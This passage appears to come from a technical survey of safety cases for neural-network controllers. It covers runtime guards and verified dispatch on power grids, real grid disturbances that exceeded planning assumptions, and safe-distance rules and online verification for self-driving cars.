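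The same study shows that a simulation's time step can change its result. On the 39-bus system without noise, the largest line angle after the load loss peaks at 81.1°, but a simulation with a time step of 0.02 seconds puts the peak at 90.4°. With finer steps, the angle does not cross 90°. The 39-bus model is more sensitive to the time step than most because its load buses have very little inertia. Even so, an assessor should ask for a similar check with finer steps on the nine-bus model, which uses steps of 0.05 seconds and a first-order approximation, and whose proof does not cover the time between steps.

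Malik's guard is the furthest from being proven safe. The network chooses whether to disconnect a line, and the guard simulates the grid one step ahead. If the simulation predicts that any line will exceed 98% of its thermal limit, the guard blocks the network's choice and takes no action. The main text describes a search for the nearest safe action, but the appendix gives this simpler rule. Malik calls safety a "runtime invariant", although nobody has proved that any set of states is invariant or that taking no action is safe.

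Malik tested each controller for up to 200 steps on a 14-bus grid with forced line outages. An unguarded neural network lasted 50 steps on average, with a peak line loading of 121% of the limit. With the guard it lasted 158 steps, but the peak was still 114%, because a line may already be overloaded after an outage and blocking the network's actions does not relieve it. A two-level network with the guard lasted all 200 steps with an average peak of 85%, and the guard intervened only once in every four runs. Most of that improvement must have come from the network, so the result gives little support to a safety case that rests on the guard.

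### Verified dispatch

Verification scales to much larger grids when the problem has no dynamics. To dispatch generators, or choose how much power each should produce, operators look for the cheapest steady operating point that meets all the loads and respects the limits on generators, voltages and lines. This problem is known as AC optimal power flow. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks to predict this operating point directly from the loads, on grids of 57 to 793 buses. On the largest grid, their fastest network was about 60,000 times as fast as a conventional solver.

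They used α,β-CROWN to bound how badly each network could violate the limits for any combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. The tool can only check whether a violation can exceed a given size, so they repeated the check with different sizes to narrow down the largest possible violation. They also trained a second version of each network with a penalty on a similar bound that is quick to compute. The table gives the largest violations for the 793-bus networks that predict every voltage, in per-unit values (fractions or multiples of a reference quantity).

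| Limit | Largest violation in 5,000 tests, penalised network | Verified bound, ordinary network | Verified bound, penalised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator active power | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |
| Bus voltage | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

"Verified" therefore means only that the violation has a proven upper bound; the network may still violate its limits. A voltage error of 0.35 is 35% of the nominal voltage, which no operator would accept. The true worst case is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.35, because the search stopped after five minutes and its bounds are loose. Giraud and colleagues point out that an operator can clamp a generator's output to its limits but cannot clamp voltages or line flows. Their best result for those quantities is on the 57-bus grid, where they proved that the penalised network never overloads a line.

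The range of loads serves as a disturbance set, and it excludes, for example, a night when demand falls to half its nominal value. More importantly, the proof treats each operating point separately. The equations contain no inertia and no time, so a dispatch that satisfies every limit could still lead to a loss of synchrony when a generator trips. Even the limits on how fast generators can move from one dispatch to the next are left to future work. This static treatment also makes 793 buses feasible, because the verifier analyses a single calculation from loads to voltages, with no feedback and no invariant set to find.

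Frequency control would still need its own proof even if the dispatch network were verified, and the network could complicate that proof. Each dispatch sets new angles between the generators, and engineers linearise the swing equation around those angles, so the coefficients K change with each dispatch. A safety case for frequency control would need either a separate invariant set for each range of dispatches or virtual disturbances large enough to cover all of them.

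## Grid disturbances that exceeded what planners assumed

Grid operators have used disturbance sets for decades, though not under that name. They choose the largest sudden loss that the grid must withstand and keep enough reserve to cover it. A designer who needs a bound for a frequency controller would probably start from the same figures. The four events below test the kind of bound that a surrogate's proof needs. Official investigators have documented all four, and no learned controller caused any of them.

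### The largest loss a grid plans for

Most operators follow the N-1 rule, where N is the number of components in service. UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* explains that the rule requires everything on the grid to be within its limits both before and after any single unplanned event, such as a short circuit on one line. For frequency, operators must hold enough fast reserve to replace the largest single generator or import link. The corresponding assumption in a surrogate's proof is that the disturbance d never exceeds that loss.

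Continental Europe is a single synchronous area, in which generators from Portugal to Poland turn in step and countries share their reserves. A 2017 European Union regulation sets the reference incident, the largest sudden imbalance those reserves must cover, at 3,000 megawatts in either direction, roughly the output of two large nuclear units. Texas, which has its own synchronous area, plans for a loss of about 2,750 megawatts.

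These figures also depend on planners' assumptions that a second large loss will not coincide with the first, that the remaining equipment will stay connected and respond as the rules require, and that the danger is an imbalance of active power rather than, for example, high voltage.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 16:52, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protection cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, and the line was back to normal about 20 seconds later. National Grid ESO (2020), which then operated the British system, was holding 1,000 megawatts of automatic reserve to cover the largest single loss. The grid lost almost twice that amount, in four stages:

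1. About 150 megawatts of small generators on local networks disconnected. Their protection can mistake a lightning strike for separation from the main grid, and the operator expected this.
2. The Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 megawatts, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station tripped, removing another 244. The total was now 1,131 megawatts.
3. The frequency fell so fast that relays sensitive to its rate of change disconnected a further 350 megawatts of small generators.
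4. Little Barford's gas turbines, which had been supplying 397 megawatts, also stopped.

The operator concluded that the trips at Hornsea and Little Barford were entirely independent of each other, according to Current±'s *Lightning strike revealed as cause of 9 August UK black out*. Neither plant's failure caused the other's, but both plants were reacting to the same lightning strike, and the N-1 rule also depends on failures not sharing a cause.

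A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose two plants each trip wrongly ten times a year. If the trips come at random moments, the two plants will trip within ten seconds of each other about once in 16,000 years. Now suppose the trips happen only during lightning strikes, of which there are 1,000 a year, and each plant has a 1% chance of tripping at each strike. Each plant still trips ten times a year, but both trip together about once a decade.

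A disturbance set with a bound of 1,900 megawatts would have covered this event, and with nearly double the reserve, the grid could probably have kept its frequency within limits. Choosing that bound in advance would have been harder. The 350 megawatts in the third stage were lost because the frequency was falling, so the designer would have had to count every generator with that type of relay, including many small ones that the operator cannot see.

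### Solar plants near Odessa, Texas, 2021 and 2022

On 9 May 2021, a fault near Odessa caused solar plants to reduce their output by 1,112 megawatts. Some of the plants were as far as 200 miles away, according to Schlottmann's *Odessa Disturbance, NERC Report of Key Findings*. The largest cause was a loss of synchronism in the phase-locked loop, the part of an inverter that tracks the timing of the grid's alternating current. TRC's *NERC issues Odessa Texas disturbance report* attributes 389 megawatts of the reduction to this problem and traces it to one manufacturer's inverters.

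A similar disturbance occurred at the same place on 4 June 2022, when a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed at 12:59. According to *2022 Odessa Disturbance Update* (Gravois, 2022), protection cleared the fault within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second, which disconnected 542 megawatts of thermal generation, as expected. A gas-fired plant in south Texas then lost 309 megawatts, and 14 solar sites lost 1,709. The total was 2,560 megawatts, nearly five times what clearing the fault had disconnected. Nine of the 14 solar sites had also lost output in May 2021, according to ERCOT (2022), the operator of the Texas grid.

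The total came close to the 2,750 megawatts that Texas plans for but did not exceed it, so it would have been within the disturbance set of a frequency controller with a proof for that full figure. Customers who had agreed to disconnect automatically in such an emergency took 1,116 megawatts of demand off the grid. Planners had wrongly assumed that inverters would stay connected and keep producing through a brief, correctly cleared fault.

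A designer who took the 2021 figure as the worst case for solar would have seen it exceeded by 54% thirteen months later. When many plants share a fault in their software or settings, each new plant with that fault increases the possible loss. In *Odessa Disturbance Illustrates Need for Immediate Industry Action on Inverter-Based Resources* (2022), NERC, the North American reliability regulator, calls many of the causes systemic and says that planning studies should capture them. A large enough bound can cover the lost megawatts, but engineers need a model of the inverters to find out which plants a given fault will affect.

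### Data centres in Northern Virginia, July 2024

Frequency planning has focused on the loss of generators, but on 10 July 2024 Northern Virginia lost about 1,500 megawatts of load, all of it data centres. NERC's *Incident Review* (2025) describes how a failed lightning arrester caused a permanent fault on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's controls were set to reconnect it automatically, three times from each end, in case the fault had cleared. Each attempt that sent current into the fault caused another voltage dip, so nearby customers experienced six dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and reduced the voltage to 25–40% of its nominal value.

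Data centres switch to batteries or generators when the voltage dips. Many would have returned to grid power within moments, but some had a scheme that counts dips and, typically after three within a minute, keeps the site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand then left the grid for hours.

The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 107% of nominal, and operators disconnected capacitors to bring it down. Neither change endangered the grid, but NERC was concerned that nobody had anticipated the loss and that such losses would grow.

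PJM, the regional grid operator, reports another loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 megawatts on 22 July 2026. The 2026 event began with an ordinary fault on a 230-kilovolt line, after which 2,970 megawatts of data centres disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required range in nine minutes.

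For frequency control, a suitable disturbance set could have covered all of these losses. Tabas and Zhang bound each load by its capacity, and a range from zero to capacity includes the complete loss of the load. However, their grid model cannot represent the second wave because it holds every voltage fixed, so a loss of load cannot raise the voltage or disconnect other customers. A study that looks at one fault at a time would also miss the effect of the counting scheme. Taken individually, the first two dips were harmless and the third was no deeper, but the scheme responded to the number of dips.

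### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe to result from high voltage. A 49-member expert panel investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, and published its findings in the *Expert Panel Final Report* in March 2026.

Voltage rises when equipment absorbs less reactive power. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their active power, regardless of the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates the effect using a typical proportion of about 0.2. Large renewable plants reduced their output by 500 megawatts in the last 90 seconds before the collapse, so they also absorbed about 100 megavars less. This pushed the voltage higher when it was already rising.

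Earlier decisions had left the grid with little to hold its voltage down. In the half hour before the blackout, power flows across the grid oscillated twice. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines consume less reactive power. While the oscillations were pulling the voltage down, operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had to reconnect these manually, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service.

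| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 MW of generation and 165 megavars of absorption |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces trip, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
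| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The system collapses |

*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that Spain had lost about 2,500 megawatts of generation, including small units, by 12:33:18. This was more than the 2,000 megawatts that EPRI (2025), an American research institute, considered Iberian reserves sufficient to cover, but less than the continental reference incident of 3,000 megawatts, and the peninsula was still connected to the rest of Europe. More reserve or inertia would not have helped much. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports simulations by the panel in which Spain and Portugal lost synchronism even with higher inertia, whereas larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade.

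The usual N-1 calculations would not have revealed the danger either. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, below both the 420-kilovolt limit in most European countries and Spain's limit of 435, but the relay was responding to the voltage on the other side. Albustami and Taha point out that standard security checks calculate steady voltages on the transmission grid and do not consider relays inside power plants. Even on the transmission side the margin was thin, since Spain required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, and some disconnected before the voltage reached their limit.

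Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) presents the event as a series of failures far beyond the N-1 rule, numbering them up to N-12. Red Eléctrica operates the Spanish grid and has an interest in this interpretation. Counting the trips separately implies that they were independent, but after the first few, each trip raised the voltage and made the next more likely. It makes more sense to include the cascade in a disturbance set as one event.

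Red Eléctrica has a stronger argument about the conventional generators it relied on for voltage control. In a statement accompanying its report, Red Eléctrica (2025) explains that its daily calculations assumed all generators would comply with the rules. The panel found that several large ones reached their required reactive output less than 75% of the time, although the rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond and imposed no financial penalty. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, notes that the operator scheduled fewer voltage-controlling generators that day than on any other day of 2025 and carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. Both accounts are compatible with the panel's finding that there was no single cause.

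Even the records of this event would be an unreliable basis for a disturbance set. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not establish why some generators tripped, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. High voltage brought down the grid, but a passage of the panel's report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026) lists no high-voltage violation for Spain. The voltage there exceeded 110% of nominal for 16 seconds, and the official incident scale counts a violation only after 30.

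### When a larger bound is enough

The table compares the four events from the point of view of a frequency controller whose proof assumes a bounded loss of power.

| Event | Loss planned for | Actual loss | Main assumption that failed | Would a larger set have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, 2019 | 1,000 MW | About 1,880 MW | Size, and independence of failures | Yes |
| Odessa, 2022 | About 2,750 MW | 2,560 MW | Response of the inverters | The set was already large enough, but predicting the loss needs an inverter model |
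| Northern Virginia, 2024 | No sudden load loss of this size | About 1,500 MW | Type of disturbance, and response of the data centres | Yes for frequency, no for voltage |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 3,000 MW across continental Europe | About 2,500 MW before loss of synchronism | Type of disturbance, plant model, and response of the generators | No |

The Iberian case needs a different model because the disturbance triggered disconnections that made it larger. The scalar example can reproduce this if relays elsewhere on the grid begin to disconnect equipment when |x| passes 0.6, and these disconnections add 0.6x to the disturbance at every step. Beyond 0.6, the next state under the surrogate is then 1.1x + d instead of 0.5x + d, so the deviation grows even when d is zero. Starting from zero, the surrogate now tolerates disturbances only up to 0.3, compared with 0.5 without the relays. A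 steady disturbance of 0.35 takes the state to 0.35, 0.525, 0.6125 and then 1.02, which is over the limit.

While disturbances stay within the assumed 0.2, the surrogate keeps the state within 0.4 of zero, so the relays never act and the designer would see no sign of them in the operating data.

A runtime guard does worse here than replacement. The guard with an allowance of 0.8 lets a network hold the state anywhere up to 1, so the network can set off the relays even when every outside disturbance is within the assumed set. A designer who knew about the relays could easily fix this by shrinking the invariant set to |x| ≤ 0.6 and the allowance to |x + u| ≤ 0.4.

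One could instead leave the relays out of the model and enlarge the disturbance set to include their effect. Within the safe interval they add at most 0.6, which brings the total to 0.8. The proof for −0.5x then fails because 0.5 + 0.8 is more than 1. Yet the surrogate is safe when it starts within 0.6 of zero and the outside disturbances stay within 0.3. Enlarging the set avoids a false guarantee, but it can also rule out a good controller, and it doesn't show that the state should stay below 0.6.

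No bound on megawatts would have been enough for a real grid. Tabas and Zhang's model has no voltage variable. The inverter model of Damare and colleagues has one but leaves out the relays of neighbouring plants.

Albustami and Taha propose a model that includes both. For each possible event, such as a trip or a rapid fall in output, they calculate the voltage at every overvoltage relay during the short time before that relay would act. They then add the effect of any relay that trips and repeat the calculation. Where a relay's setting is uncertain, they use bounds on it, and they mark a plant as undecided if its data are insufficient. In simulations of four standard test grids and a 2,000-bus grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method identified every event that led to a second trip within that time, and no plant it classified as safe then tripped. Because these results are simulated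 and cover only the first moments after each event, they do not establish an invariant set. But they suggest that the cascade was predictable with the right model and accurate relay settings. The panel found that many generators' settings differed from the requirements, so an assessor could not have assumed the required settings.

### Load shedding outside the design set

A disturbance larger than planners assumed seldom leads to a blackout. Of the four events above, only the Iberian one ended in collapse. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) estimates that there are one or two major power failures a year worldwide. After the 2019 event, National Grid said that it handles over 1,000 lightning strikes a year with no loss of supply to customers, according to Windfair.

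Grids have a last resort called load shedding, in which relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls below preset levels. In Britain, the first block disconnects at 48.8 Hz. According to The Independent, load shedding on 9 August 2019 cut off about 5% of demand to protect the other 95%. Ofgem's *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage* found that more than a million consumers lost power or suffered disruption, but the rest of the system survived a loss of generation almost twice as large as its reserve.

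In the scalar example, a steady disturbance of 0.6 is too large for the surrogate and would eventually bring the state to 1.2. If load shedding reduces the disturbance to 0.4 once the state passes 1, the state settles at 0.8. The state left the safe interval, so the surrogate's guarantee failed, but the system recovers. A safety case for a frequency controller can reasonably rely on this recovery, provided it counts the disconnected customers as a harm and does not treat load shedding as part of normal control.

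Load shedding helps only against the type of disturbance it was designed for. In Spain, it disconnected about 2,000 megawatts of pumps starting at 49.5 Hz, then industrial and other customers starting at 49 Hz. The panel confirmed that the scheme worked as specified. But removing load also raises the voltage, and Red Eléctrica says that this spread the voltage problem to the northern half of the country. Meanwhile, a direct-current link continued to export 1,000 megawatts to France because operators had switched it to constant power to damp the earlier oscillations.

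With rooftop solar, a district can produce more power than it uses, and disconnecting it then makes the shortage worse. The panel recommends that future schemes detect the direction of flow and leave such districts connected.

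## Road vehicles: safe-distance rules that limit a learned driver

Most disturbances on a road come from other people's decisions, such as a driver braking ahead, a van changing lane or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. No equipment rating limits what these people may do next, so anyone who wants to prove the car safe has to decide which of their actions it must handle safely.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known set of safe-distance rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A planner, which may be a neural network, chooses the route, lane and speed, and the rules restrict it only when another road user comes too close.

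The argument for proving safety is that testing takes too long. Human driving in the United States causes a fatal accident about once in a million hours. Showing that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again. Simulation has a similar weakness, because a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one planner may leave out the human reactions that a different planner would provoke.

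### The safe following distance

The simplest RSS rule is that a car must not hit another from behind. Let v₁ be the car's own speed and v₂ the speed of the car ahead. The worst case that the rule considers has three parts:

1. The car takes a response time ρ to react and may accelerate by up to a in the meantime. It travels v₁ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v₁ + aρ.
2. It then brakes at b₁ or harder, and needs at most (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) to stop.
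3. The car ahead brakes at b₂ at most, and travels at least v₂²/(2b₂) before it stops.

The gap has to cover the difference:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂),

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough when b₁ is smaller than b₂. Once the two speeds are equal, the car ahead slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The following car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres. If the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 metres instead of 56.25, and the safe distance rises to about 90 metres.

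Under RSS, any smaller gap is dangerous. For the first ρ seconds after the gap becomes dangerous, the car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof is by induction. A gap always becomes dangerous before a collision, and each dangerous period ends with a safe gap or a standstill.

The safe gaps do not form an invariant set by themselves. Suppose the car ahead starts braking when the gap is 79.1 metres. Half a second later, the following car is travelling at 31 m/s, the car ahead at 26 m/s, and the gap is 77.9 metres. The formula now gives a safe gap of 101.5 metres, but 77.9 metres is just enough if the following car brakes at once, because it has already used its response time. An invariant set for this rule therefore has to include how long the gap has been dangerous.

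RSS has a similar formula for the sideways distance between cars side by side, and a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too small. The car can treat every other road user separately and obey the strictest resulting limit, which reduces the computation needed. This works only if the rules don't conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a duty to speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind could contradict the duty to brake for the car in front.

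*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of the rules for motion along the lane. The paper uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and extends the guarantee to executable Python code.

A reviewer should still check that b₁ is smaller than b₂, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b₁ for robotic cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. With 8 m/s² for the car itself and 4 m/s² for the car ahead, the formula gives a safe distance of zero at 30 m/s, but the cars close by 0.75 metres during the response and another 1.1 metres before their speeds match.

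### Other drivers as the disturbance set

The limit b₂ describes what other drivers may do, so it belongs to the disturbance set. The limits ρ and b₁, which the manufacturer can measure, belong to the plant model. The table shows how each affects the safe distance at 30 m/s, and how many five-metre cars could pass in one lane if all kept exactly that distance.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
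|---|---|---|
| None (the example above) | 79 m | 1,280 |
| Car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² | 90 m | 1,130 |
| Car ahead stops instantly | 135 m | 770 |
| Response takes 1 second | 103 m | 1,000 |
| Own braking only 3 m/s² | 119 m | 870 |
| Own braking at least 6 m/s² | 39 m | 2,450 |

Suppose the car keeps a gap of 79.1 metres and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case that the rule allows, the car hits the one ahead at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). If it brakes at 4.5 m/s² instead of 4, it stops in time. Spare braking power therefore protects against a wrong assumption about other drivers, as long as the car uses it.

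Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. The engineering association IEEE has since published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's overview of the draft (2022), the standard lists driving scenarios and the properties of other road users that a safety model must bound in each. For a car following another, the model must bound only the leader's maximum braking. For a car with another behind it, the model must also bound the follower's response time, maximum acceleration and minimum braking. For a pedestrian crossing the road, it must bound walking speed, change of direction and response time.

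The standard gives these bounds as symbols, without numbers. They are meant to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which is behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. The overview found only two numerical precedents in regulation, one of them a German rule under which cars ahead are assumed to brake at no more than 10 m/s².

A companion review of 30 documents reports average walking speeds at crossings of around 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, but a highest running speed of 12.4 m/s for a jaywalker, about as fast as a world-record sprinter. Neither figure is a sensible bound everywhere. Using the average would exclude anyone who runs, while using the highest speed would make cars crawl past every occupied pavement.

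IEEE (2024) followed with a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on choosing values, updating them as a scene develops and validating the choice. IEEE warns that complying with this practice does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE 2846 lists ways to verify a model, such as formal methods, simulation and road tests, but sets no pass mark. An assessor can therefore use IEEE 2846 to find a missing assumption, but needs other evidence to decide whether 8 m/s² is enough.

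### Checking every plan against all legal behaviour

A following-distance rule reacts to the current gap. Online verification checks the car's whole plan before the car carries it out. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a version that works with any planner. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory, usually based on what other road users will most likely do.
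2. The verifier computes every place that each road user could occupy at each future moment while obeying traffic law.
3. It finds the last point on the trajectory from which the car can still escape by braking or swerving.
4. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which avoids all those places and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable spot.
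5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the new plan. If it fails, the car keeps to the previous verified plan, including its fail-safe ending.

The car starts from a standstill, and in every later cycle it has either a new verified plan or an earlier one that is still valid. The fail-safe planner serves as the surrogate, and the verifier serves as the runtime guard. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same combination to driving decisions made by a language model.

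The choice of fail-safe manoeuvre affects how often the guard intervenes. If another car can accelerate or brake at up to a, the stretch of road it might occupy after t seconds grows by at², until its top speed or a standstill limits the growth. A gentler stop that takes twice as long can therefore quadruple the uncertainty about the other car's position. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) chose braking of 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and avoiding excessive caution.

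Pek and Althoff ran 127 tests with a BMW 7-series on a test track. To show that safety did not depend on the planner, they wrote a malicious one that chose random speeds, swerved from side to side and ignored obstacles. The car stopped in front of a foam vehicle, swerved onto the shoulder when another car cut in and braked, and steered around a pedestrian. It remained safe in every test. But the moving road users were simulated, so the tests examined the planning and the car's response much more than its ability to track real traffic.

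Pek (2020) recorded denser traffic in Munich and later ran the verifier on the recordings (*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*). In a left turn across oncoming cars and a cycle lane, the verifier could not rule out a collision if the car had to wait for a cyclist halfway through, so the fail-safe trajectory stopped before the junction. The conditions on the trajectory's final state also prevented it from stopping inside the junction. Althoff, quoted in TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, concluded that in simulations based on everyday traffic, the module prevented accidents without reducing driving performance.

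A separate study measured unnecessary interventions. A human drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times, and the verifier later checked the driver's inputs. In the drive with the most failed checks, 6,056 of 6,157 checks passed and 101 failed. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Reason for the failed check | Checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
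| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Solver found no trajectory | 14 | No |
| Car ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

The 1.6% failure rate works out to roughly four failed checks a minute, since a drive took about 23 minutes. Many of these failures belonged to the same incident, and the longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Most of the 54 unjustified interventions look fixable, since better maps and right-of-way rules would remove 40 of them. The verifier never controlled the car on these roads, so the study can't show how drivers behind would have reacted to the braking.

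The parameters need as much scrutiny as the results. The prediction assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, which excludes joggers, and that other vehicles accelerate at no more than 5 m/s². If the second limit also applies to braking, it is half the German figure. At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), with own braking of 4 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the safe distance is then 9 metres, compared with 19 metres under the German assumption. Pek and Althoff largely leave errors in following the planned trajectory to other work, and suggest allowing for them by enlarging the obstacles.

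### Two driving stacks in production cars

Carmakers have begun to sell vehicles with a related arrangement. NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end network, which goes from sensor data to driving decisions, for core driving. A conventional safety stack, which NVIDIA describes as safety-certified, runs in parallel and adds "redundancy and safety guardrails". NVIDIA offers the platform for uses ranging from supervised driver assistance to cars that drive themselves under defined conditions.

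An assessor cannot tell from the label "safety-certified" what anyone has proved about collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether a correctly working system makes safe decisions. They point out that even the most functionally safe vehicle can crash because of bad logic. ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for functional safety, does not cover nominal safety.

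The way the two stacks interact also determines what needs proof. Spyrosoft's *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, a software contractor's second-hand account, describes an arbiter that picks the safer and more comfortable of two proposed trajectories, and a mathematical rule called the Safety Force Field that sets an outer limit on both. If this account is right, a proof of collision avoidance could cover the outer limit alone, provided nothing downstream can override it. If the arbiter could override the limit, the proof would have to cover the arbiter too.

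An assessor would therefore need the rule, the limits it assumes on other road users' behavior, and evidence that the running code implements the rule. The code can be proved correct, and the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites rule checkers whose logic has been formally verified. It adds that lighter monitors, which compare distances and speeds with thresholds, are standard in practice.

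### Obstacles that the guard cannot see

All these guards work from a description of the surroundings, which in a modern car usually comes from neural networks. Designers can allow for small measurement errors if they can bound them. In the worked example, overestimating the leader's speed by 2 m/s makes the calculated distance about 7 metres too short, so the designer can add the missing metres. But adding distance can't compensate for an obstacle that the car fails to detect.

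Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the car should have at least two independent systems for detecting each object. If each system misses something important in one hour out of 30,000, both will miss something in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Engineers can check each system on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, far less than a test of the whole car would need. The argument depends on the systems failing independently, as the N-1 rule does for grid components. If even 1% of one system's misses share a cause, such as fog, with the other's, both will miss together about once in 3 million hours.

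Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, guard the perception network directly with a safety layer that includes a conventional obstacle detector. The detector looks for clusters of points in data from a lidar, a laser scanner. It is geometrically guaranteed to find any obstacle at least kx + b tall at distance x, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which the detector is certain to find a relevant obstacle. If that distance is 50 metres, a car with a half-second response and braking of 4 m/s² must stay below about 18 m/s.

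An earlier version, Perception Simplex, braked for anything near the car's path. The new one uses the network's lane detection to decide whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane, and only eases off the throttle for one in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues tested both in a simulator, making the network miss a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each arrangement:

| | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
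|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle near the lane: collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle near the lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

The safety layer can also pass information about the obstacle to the planner, which can then look for a way around it. In a separate simulator with a planner that accepted this information, the car completed 29 of 39 routes that had an obstacle in its lane. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested both improvements in one system.

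The guarantee assumes static obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by comparing lane detection to brakes, since a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe anyway. Their claim that using the lane information adds no new way to fail is too generous, because if the network misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane boundary, Perception Simplex still brakes, whereas the new version may only ease off the throttle. Their formulas give the new version a higher risk when obstacle detection and lane detection both fail. In the network they tested, both functions use the same camera and lidar data, so a safety case would need evidence that the two rarely fail together.

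### Caution and the flow of traffic

Wider limits on other drivers' behaviour make the proof apply more often but also make the car less practical. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) notes that if every nearby driver were trying to hit the car, dense traffic would bring a collision every few seconds. Even the 79-metre gap in the example is well above the 60 metres a driver leaves under the two-second rule. Other drivers will move into a gap that size, and the car then has to slow down to open a new one.

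Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) makes agile driving an explicit goal of RSS and rejects defensive driving that blocks traffic. A practical way to meet that goal within the formula is to guarantee harder braking. Raising the car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² halves the required gap to 39 metres, without assuming anything more favourable about the car ahead. The manufacturer would have to prove that the car can brake at 6 m/s² with worn tyres and on wet roads, or use a lower figure when it rains.

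In the Munich drives, the driver's failure to keep a safe distance caused 26 of the 47 justified alarms. This suggests another reply, that some of what looks like excessive caution is simply the distance people should keep but don't. That argument may persuade a regulator more readily than it persuades the drivers queuing behind the vehicle.

### Blameless collisions

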